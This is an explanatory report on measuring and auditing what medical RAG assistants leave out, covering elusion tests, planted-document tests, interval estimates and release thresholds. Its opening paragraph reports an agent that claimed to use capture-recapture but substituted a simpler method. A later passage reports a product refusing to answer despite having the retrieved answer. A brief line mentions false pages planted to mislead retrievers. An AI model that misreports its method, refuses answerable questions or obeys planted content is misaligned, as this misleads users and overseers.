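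In 2025 and 2026, nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of what a RAG system missed. The closest work concerns AI agents. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to incomplete logs of what agents did, using synthetic data. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes a task in which an agent was told to use capture-recapture to estimate the number of useful documents in several sources. The agent named the method but instead scaled up a small sample. On a second attempt, it made 450 draws from one source and saw 391 different documents, 336 of them once and 51 twice.

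Counts like these allow an estimate from a single system. Chao's estimator, a standard formula, squares the number of items seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. Here that gives 336² / (2 × 51), or about 1,100 unseen documents. An evaluator could run a RAG system many times and apply the formula to the studies it cites. This would estimate how many more studies the system might still cite in further runs, but not how many it can never find. In Liu and colleagues' test of three chatbots, 720 answers together still omitted 114 of the 442 studies.

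### Reading a sample of what no search returned

Lawyers who must hand over every relevant document in a case often check what their search left behind. They read a random sample of the unretrieved documents, which they call an elusion test. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) gives the definition:

elusion = relevant unretrieved documents / all unretrieved documents

Suppose a system found 50 relevant papers and left 10,000 documents unretrieved. An evaluator reads a random 300 of the unretrieved documents and finds nothing relevant. Each relevant paper the system missed had a 97% chance of being left out of this sample. If the system had missed 100 papers, the chance that all of them were left out would be about 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 5%. At 95% confidence, the evaluator can therefore rule out only that the system missed more than about 100 papers. Recall could be as low as 50/150,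 or one third.

A low elusion rate does not guarantee high recall. In an example from *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026), a review selects 100,000 documents, of which 55,000 are relevant, and discards 900,000. Elusion is 5%, meaning that 5% of the discarded documents are relevant. The review therefore misses 45,000 relevant documents, and its recall is 55%.

Legal teams often use a sample of about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces this custom to a calculation that 2,399 documents are enough to estimate elusion within 2 percentage points. In a set of 10,000 unretrieved documents, 2 points is 200 documents, or four times as many as the system found. Grossman and Cormack calculate that even if a sample of 1,600 contains nothing relevant, the elusion rate could be as high as 0.23%. In a database of 30 million papers, that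 would be 69,000 missed papers.

Rare contrary studies are even harder to detect. If two contrary trials are among the 10,000 unretrieved documents, a random sample of 300 has only a 6% chance of including either. The evaluator would have to read about 7,800 documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A language model could read all 10,000 at modest cost, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of them, a person would have to check about 100 false alarms along with the two real trials.

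Stratified sampling concentrates the reading where decisive evidence is likely to be. Suppose 250 of the 10,000 documents are regulators' notices, guidelines or trial reports that contain a phrase such as "no difference". The evaluator reads all 250 and a random 50 of the rest, which is still 300 documents. If both contrary trials are in the smaller group, the evaluator will now read both of them. To estimate the total, the evaluator has to scale each group's result to the size of the group:

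estimated missed = sum over groups of (documents in the group × relevant share of its sample)

However, the limit on everything else is much weaker. If the 50 other documents contain nothing relevant, the remaining group could still hold about 570 relevant ones at 95% confidence. The evaluator must also guess correctly where the contrary evidence is. A trial report that says "patients on the drug died sooner" would end up in the group the evaluator barely reads.

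### Relevant documents that a reviewer rejected

An elusion test covers only documents that nobody reviewed, so it can't detect relevant ones that a reviewer saw and wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by a consultant at a legal search company, illustrates this with an invented collection of five million documents:

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
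|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and accepted | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewed and rejected | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never reviewed | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

Sampling only the last group gives a recall estimate of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%, because this method counts every accepted document as relevant and every rejected one as irrelevant. Sampling all three groups gives an estimate of 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. The example is extreme, since 40% of the rejected documents are relevant, but real reviews have shown gaps of a similar size.

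*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of test on 169,000 documents in an Irish lawsuit. In five of the six categories with both results, the elusion test put recall 16 to 36 percentage points higher than a blind stratified sample did, and in the sixth it put recall 14 points lower. The largest gap was between 91% and 55%. The original reviewers knew that their elusion samples were not supposed to contain relevant documents, which could have influenced them. But when an independent reviewer read the same samples, the estimates were still too high in four of the six categories. Two of the paper's authors developed a search tool that competes with the one under test, and they have long argued for stratified samples.

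A June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, reported in Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, found the same problem. Twenty-four reviewers had worked through 45,004 documents using a learning algorithm. The elusion test gave a recall of 100%, but a random sample of the whole collection gave 64%. The sample had only 73 relevant documents, so the second figure has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. After reading an AI tool's reasoning, the expert who labelled the sample also changed his mind about ten documents he had marked as irrelevant.

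In April 2025, a judge in US litigation over insulin prices rejected a defendant's plan to use an elusion sample and required sampling from the full collection, according to ACEDS.

No RAG evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used an elusion test. Such a test would need separate samples of the passages that reached the generator, those that a reranker or screening step dropped, and those that the system never retrieved. In Lau and Golder's study, Elicit found 34 of the needed publications and then screened them out, so a sample of only what it never found would have missed all 34.

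### Planting and removing a known document

A different approach is to test the system on a document whose importance the evaluator already knows. For the invented migraine drug X, a planted-evidence test could work as follows:

1. The evaluator makes a test copy of the collection and asks about the drug ten times, because answers vary between runs.
2. The evaluator adds a report of a large trial in which the drug did no better than a placebo, processes it like any other document, and asks ten more times.
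3. For each run, the evaluator records whether the retriever returned the report, whether the answer mentioned it, and whether the conclusion changed.
4. As a control, the evaluator replaces the report with an irrelevant document of similar length and repeats the runs.

The writing stage is at fault if the retriever returns the report every time but the answer still recommends the drug without reservation, and the search is at fault if the retriever never returns the report. Because only one document differs between the conditions, a consistent change in the answer is good evidence that the document caused it.

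A removal test instead deletes a real document from the copy. If the answer stays the same without the regulator's kidney warning, the warning may have had no influence on it. But another document may repeat the warning, or the model may have learned it in training, so the evaluator should remove every document that contains it and check whether the answer still mentions kidney disease.

These tests show how a system responds to particular documents, not how many others it misses. If it finds 27 of 30 planted documents, its success rate on such documents is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 98%. This kind of rate can be used to estimate how many real documents exist only if planted and real ones are equally easy to find. Suppose a system finds 18 of 20 planted papers and 50 real ones. There would be about 56 real papers if it also found 90% of those, but 100 if they were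 harder to find and it found only half.

Artificial documents are probably easier to find than real ones. An evaluator tends to write a short text about one finding, in much the same words as the question, and retrievers favour such texts. Joshi and colleagues' deletion test shows how much the recovery rate for test passages can exceed the rate for all relevant passages. For 91 questions, they removed relevant passages from what the retriever had returned and checked whether Re:CAP could find them again. It recovered 98% to 100% of them but found only about 90% of all the relevant passages for those questions. The retriever had already returned the deleted passages once, so they were among the easiest to find.

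Real documents make a fairer test if nobody has used them to tune the search. *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure* describes a review team that listed 30 important articles and adjusted its search terms to retrieve them. The final search found 29, which the team reported as 96.7% comprehensiveness, but this mainly shows that the tuning worked. Even if the team had kept the list separate, a search that finds only about 83% of relevant articles could plausibly have found 29 of the 30. Articles that experts can name from memory are also probably easier to find than most. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) compares its search with the reference lists of two related surveys and more cautiously calls the result a relative measure, not an estimate of absolute recall.

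Researchers have planted false pages to mislead retrievers, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have added a genuine contrary trial or safety warning to a full collection and measured whether a RAG system's answer changed. An evaluator could make such a test realistic by keeping a real trial report out of the collection until the test, or by taking a report on another drug and changing only the names. The report would keep its original length and cautious wording, with the main result several pages in.

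## How should an omission audit be run?

An auditor needs a sample of real questions, an expert's list of the decisive evidence for each, and a log of what the system retrieved and wrote. With these, the auditor can measure how much decisive evidence the answers leave out and find the stage where it was lost. Few published evaluations of medical RAG systems do this, and official guidance rarely calls for it.

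### What evaluators report now

*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a scoping review in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, covers 157 studies of such systems in health care from January 2024 to mid-May 2026. Only 47 of them (29.9%) evaluated retrieval separately from the final answer, and 32 of those reported some form of recall. Of all 157 studies, 41 (26.1%) checked whether the retrieved evidence supported the answer, 9 (5.7%) tested how a system handled conflicting evidence, and 45 (28.7%) formally assessed safety.

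The reviewers had no category for omissions, so the number of studies that measured them is unknown. The safety figure is a poor substitute because it combines studies that screened for contraindications, which could catch a missing warning, with studies that tested whether a system blocks harmful content, which could not.

These figures also cover only what the studies reported, and some teams may have run checks they didn't write up. But 140 of the 157 studies tested systems only offline, and three monitored a system in real use. Of the 94 studies that used human raters, 26 reported how well the raters agreed.

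### What official guidance asks for

The clearest official demand is in NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health*, which covers software that drafts notes from recorded consultations. Under version 2, hospitals should clarify a supplier's evidence of accuracy, including validation by users such as clinicians on the "rate of errors, omissions and other dysfunctions", but the guidance sets no acceptable rate. Hospitals should also collect and analyse their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. NHS England published a third version on 29 July 2026.

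The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of health care organisations and technology companies, has written guidance for RAG decision-support tools that retrieve medical evidence for clinicians and display the references. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* suggests at least 90% agreement with specialty guidelines, 100% verifiable citations and hallucinations in fewer than 5% of outputs with references. It sets no target for completeness, which clinicians are to score by hand. A tool could meet all three targets and still leave out a kidney warning if evaluators judge agreement only on what the answer contains.

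The same framework does recommend measuring recall of contraindications, drug interactions and similar risks against expert-verified answers. This tests for omissions, but the framework sets no numerical target for it either.

CHAI's recommendations for consultation software are more specific. CHAI defines an omission rate for context such as a patient's concerns or social circumstances:

omission rate = important contextual elements missing from the note / important contextual elements in the transcript or reference

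For medical terms, it suggests a recall of at least 0.90 as a local target if the human annotations are good. It also recommends escalating any missed high-risk medication, allergy, diagnosis or follow-up instruction. An auditor of a RAG system could likewise combine an average target with a separate rule for dangerous omissions.

The US Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on January 6, 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI, so developers won't find a test for RAG omissions there.

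### Choosing the questions

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant that answers its doctors' questions about medicines, including drug X, the invented migraine drug. The auditor first lists the decisions that depend on the answers, such as whether to prescribe a drug, what dose to give, and which patients should avoid it. Without this list, the experts have no common basis for judging which facts are decisive.

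The assistant's log holds 6,000 questions from the past three months. About 600 of them concern a drug with a serious warning, a recent guideline change or disputed evidence. A simple random sample of 80 questions would include only about eight of these, so the auditor draws 50 questions from the 600 and 30 from the other 5,400. The auditor keeps the doctors' wording but removes anything that identifies a patient.

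Pharmacists then search for the evidence themselves and list the decisive items for each question before they see the assistant's answers. They find 150 items for the first group and 50 for the second. They mark 60 of the 200 as severe, meaning that leaving the item out could lead to serious injury.

### Freezing the system and keeping a log

The engineers should make a fixed copy of the collection and record the versions of the model, prompt, retriever and reranker, along with settings such as k and the length limit. If someone adds a guideline to the collection halfway through the test, it will be unclear which system the results describe.

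*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a comparison of commercial and custom-built RAG systems, uses strict controls. Its software checks one vendor's model setting before every run and stops if the setting has changed. It also writes every request and every judge's vote to an append-only log, and a separate program recalculates the results from that log.

The log for an omission audit must include the exact passages that reached the generator. It should also list the candidates that the retriever found but the reranker dropped, since omissions caused by the reranker need a different fix. Answers vary from run to run, so the auditor should decide in advance how many runs to make. The figures below assume one run per question.

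### Finding the stage to repair

For each decisive item, the auditor records whether the collection contained it, whether it reached the generator and whether the answer stated it. Suppose the 200 items come out like this:

| In the collection | Reached the generator | Stated in the answer | Items | What to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 166 | Nothing |
| Yes | No | Yes | 4 | Retrieval, because the answer relied on the model's memory |
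| Yes | Yes | No | 9 | Prompt, length limit or model |
| Yes | No | No | 14 | Chunking, search or reranking |
| No | No | No | 7 | Collection |

The answers stated 170 items and missed 30. Retrieval is the first thing to repair, because it failed to return 18 items that were in the collection, and the model supplied only four of those from its training. Seven other items were never in the collection, so either someone has to add the documents or the assistant has to say which sources it doesn't cover.

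The nine items that reached the generator but not the answer need a closer look because some of the answers may be refusals. In pilot runs for *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, a third of one commercial product's failures were refusals to answer even though the retrieved text contained the answer. Loosening an instruction to decline could fix such refusals, but it wouldn't help when an answer dropped a warning to stay under a word limit.

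### Checking the grades

Two pharmacists separately grade all 60 severe items, because language models grade omissions unreliably. A language model grades the other 140, and the pharmacists check a random 40 of those.

Suppose they overturn four of the 40 grades, two in each direction. The total is then probably about right, but around one in ten individual grades is wrong, so someone should confirm each miss before an engineer tries to fix it. If all four had changed from "stated" to "missing", the same error rate would imply 14 more misses among the 140 items, and the share of decisive items stated would fall from 85% to 78%.

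The pharmacists will sometimes disagree with each other too. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) plans a similar check, in which two people rate the same 40 web pages. The plan is to keep both original ratings and report agreement before the raters settle their differences, because raters who have discussed every disagreement will appear to agree perfectly.

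### How certain is 85%?

The assistant stated 170 of 200 items, or 85%. A standard way to find the range of true rates that fit such a result is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed share, n the number of items and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.85 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 79% to 89%. An auditor who reports only "85%" hides the possibility that the assistant omits a fifth of the decisive evidence on questions like these.

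Even a perfect score leaves doubt about the true miss rate. If the assistant misses a share r of items, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent items is (1 − r)ⁿ. For n = 100 and r = 3%, that chance is about 5%, so a perfect score on 100 items is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 3%. The upper limit at this 5% level is roughly 3/n.

Both calculations treat the items as independent, which they aren't. One failed search can lose every decisive item for a question. With an average of m items per question, the audit contains only as much information as a smaller number of independent items:

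effective number of items ≈ n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how strongly items from the same question succeed or fail together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same result). The 80 questions average 2.5 items each. If ρ is 0.4, the 200 items give as much information as 125 independent ones, and the interval widens to 78–90%. If ρ is 1, they give only as much as 80 independent items, and the interval widens to 76–91%.

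An auditor can avoid guessing ρ by using a bootstrap. A program randomly draws 50 questions from the first group and 30 from the second, with replacement, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each question's items together and calculates the share stated. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

*The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a study of how shortening retrieved text affects citations, uses this method. It resamples 944 questions on one dataset. On another, made up of questions about research papers, it resamples 271 papers, presumably because questions about the same paper tend to succeed or fail together. Similarly, ten of the hospital's questions about drug X could all fail if the drug's safety notice is missing from the collection, so the auditor should resample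 drugs rather than individual questions.

The bootstrap fails when there are no misses, because every repetition then gives 100%. In that case, a cautious auditor can count questions instead of items. If the assistant missed none of 100 items from 40 questions, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 7%.

There is one more correction to make, because the auditor deliberately drew too many difficult questions. The assistant stated 123 of 150 items (82%) in the first group and 47 of 50 (94%) in the second. Scaled up to the full log, the first group has 600 × 3 = 1,800 decisive items and the second has 5,400 × 50/30 = 9,000. The estimate for all 6,000 questions is then:

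(0.82 × 1,800 + 0.94 × 9,000) / 10,800 = 92%

The 85% describes the audit's mix of questions, and the 92% describes ordinary use. The 92% is less certain than it looks, because five sixths of its weight depends on just 50 items. The report should include both figures, along with the 82%, which is the most relevant to a doctor asking about a risky drug.

### What to report beside the omission rate

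Suppose the engineers improve the search and remove the word limit, then run the same questions again:

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Median answer length | 180 words | 260 words |
| Questions refused | 2 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Decisive items stated | 170 of 200 | 178 of 200 |
| Severe items missed | 3 of 60 | 4 of 60 |

Faithfulness barely changes, so measuring it would not have exposed the extra eight items. The new answers are also 44% longer, and a doctor in a hurry may not reach the warning in the last paragraph. CHAI recommends a similar comparison for consultation notes, with a review of any large increase in length, especially if the added text doesn't make the notes more complete or correct. Here the longer answers did add decisive evidence, but the auditor would still want to know how far down the page it appears.

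Because both versions answered the same questions, the auditor can compare them item by item. Suppose version 2 gained 12 items and lost four. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the evidence for an overall improvement is suggestive but not strong. The four lost items deserve more attention than the average because at least one of them was severe. I would not accept a new and dangerous omission in exchange for eight better answers elsewhere without first finding out why it happened.

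### Setting a release threshold

A single pass mark for all decisive items would be a mistake. Version 1's answers included 57 of the 60 severe items, or 95%. That would exceed a recall target of 0.90, even though omissions in three answers could seriously injure a patient.

The hospital could instead set one rule for each level of severity. For less severe items, it might require 90% or, to be strict, require the lower end of the interval to reach 90%. For severe items, it might block the release until engineers have fixed every known miss, then require no misses on 100 new severe items, each from a different question. As shown above, no misses in 100 items would rule out a true miss rate much above 3%.

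Under the strict rule, which allows no misses, an assistant that truly misses 1% of severe items would fail a 100-item test 63% of the time. Allowing one miss in 157 items gives the same protection against a 3% miss rate, and this assistant would then pass 53% of the time instead of 37%. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes 299 items with no misses.

Whether 3% is acceptable is a judgement that depends on how bad the injury would be, how likely a doctor is to catch the omission, and what doctors would use if they didn't have the assistant. For some severe items, the hospital can avoid that judgement by having ordinary software recognise a drug's name and display the regulator's warning beside every answer about it, whatever the model writes.

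### When to repeat the audit, and what it costs

Any change to the model, prompt, retriever, chunking or collection can bring back an omission that the engineers fixed. Some changes happen without the hospital's knowledge. Badagi and colleagues warn that a cloud provider can update a model and alter its behaviour across an entire application without notice, so they recommend running tests continuously. A new safety notice should also trigger an update to the evidence set and a new test, even if the assistant is unchanged.

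For deployed systems, *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* suggests periodic repeat audits, version tracking, and thresholds that trigger a return to an earlier version. These suggestions come from gaps in the literature, and nobody has tested them together. The hospital could reasonably run the existing questions automatically every week and do a full audit with new questions once or twice a year.

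Once engineers have used the old questions to make repairs, the new ones are essential. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) develops statistical guarantees on how much relevant material a retriever misses, and it likewise keeps its test labels separate from those used to design the search. Its guarantees apply only to retrieval, so the hospital would still have to test whether the answers use what the retriever finds.

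Building the evidence set takes most of the time. If a pharmacist spends two hours per question searching for evidence and, like Pradeep and colleagues' assessors, an hour editing each drafted list, 80 questions take 240 hours, or six working weeks. Grading is much faster. At three minutes per grade, two pharmacists need six hours in total for the 60 severe items and another two for the sample of 40.

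A hospital that can't afford a larger audit could start with 20 questions about its most dangerous drugs. That is too few to certify the assistant, but if the first five answers omit the kidney warning, the hospital can conclude that the assistant needs repair without calculating a confidence interval.

### What outsiders can audit

A patient group, a journalist or a hospital buying a commercial assistant can still ask it questions and compare the answers with an expert list of the evidence that should appear. This measures the omissions a reader would face, which is the most important result. Without logs, though, an outsider usually can't tell whether the assistant failed to retrieve the missing evidence or retrieved it and left it out of the answer.

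*A real-world analysis of AI chatbot performance for medicines information enquiries* shows a way to do this with relatively little work. In January 2024, the researchers gave Gemini and Copilot questions that a medicines information service in Christchurch, New Zealand, had answered two months earlier. Two pharmacists and a clinical pharmacologist compared the chatbots' answers with the service's own. They judged only six of 40 to be correct and to contain enough information to begin managing the patient. Those chatbots are long out of date, but the method is still useful because the service had already written the reference answers, which take the most effort to produce. The team also recorded whether a chatbot's answer prompted a review of the reference, which guards against treating the experts' version as complete.

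Buyers have more power than other outsiders because they can make testing a condition of sale. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how the province did this for software that writes notes from medical consultations. Its procurement agency gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals reviewed the resulting notes. Of the 20 vendors it approved, 17 had missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one test, and six had missed them in both.

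The failure rate depends heavily on which of those two counts is used. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, puts the rate of incomplete notes at 30%, which matches the six vendors that failed both tests. The rate is 85% if vendors that failed at least one test are counted. According to the institute, participants at its meeting cautioned that the results apply to tools in use through summer 2025.

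Ontario's test had little influence on which vendors won approval. Accuracy counted for 4% of the score and had no minimum, so a vendor could have scored zero for accuracy and still qualified. The vendors also produced their notes without evaluators watching, which would have let them run a recording several times and submit the best result. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario recommends live demonstrations and minimum scores for critical criteria.

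Outsiders can recover some of the missing information about which stage failed. Some products return their citations or retrieved passages through an API, and *Why RAGs Hallucinate* uses these, where available, to assign failures to stages. Citations alone can mislead, because an assistant may retrieve a warning but neither use nor cite it, which would make the omission look like a failed search.

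If an answer about drug X omits the kidney warning, an outside auditor can open a new conversation and ask whether the drug is safe for people with kidney disease. If the new answer cites the regulator's notice, the assistant can reach the document, so a gap in the collection didn't cause the omission. The auditor should save the date, the exact question and the full answer each time, since the vendor may change the product at any time.
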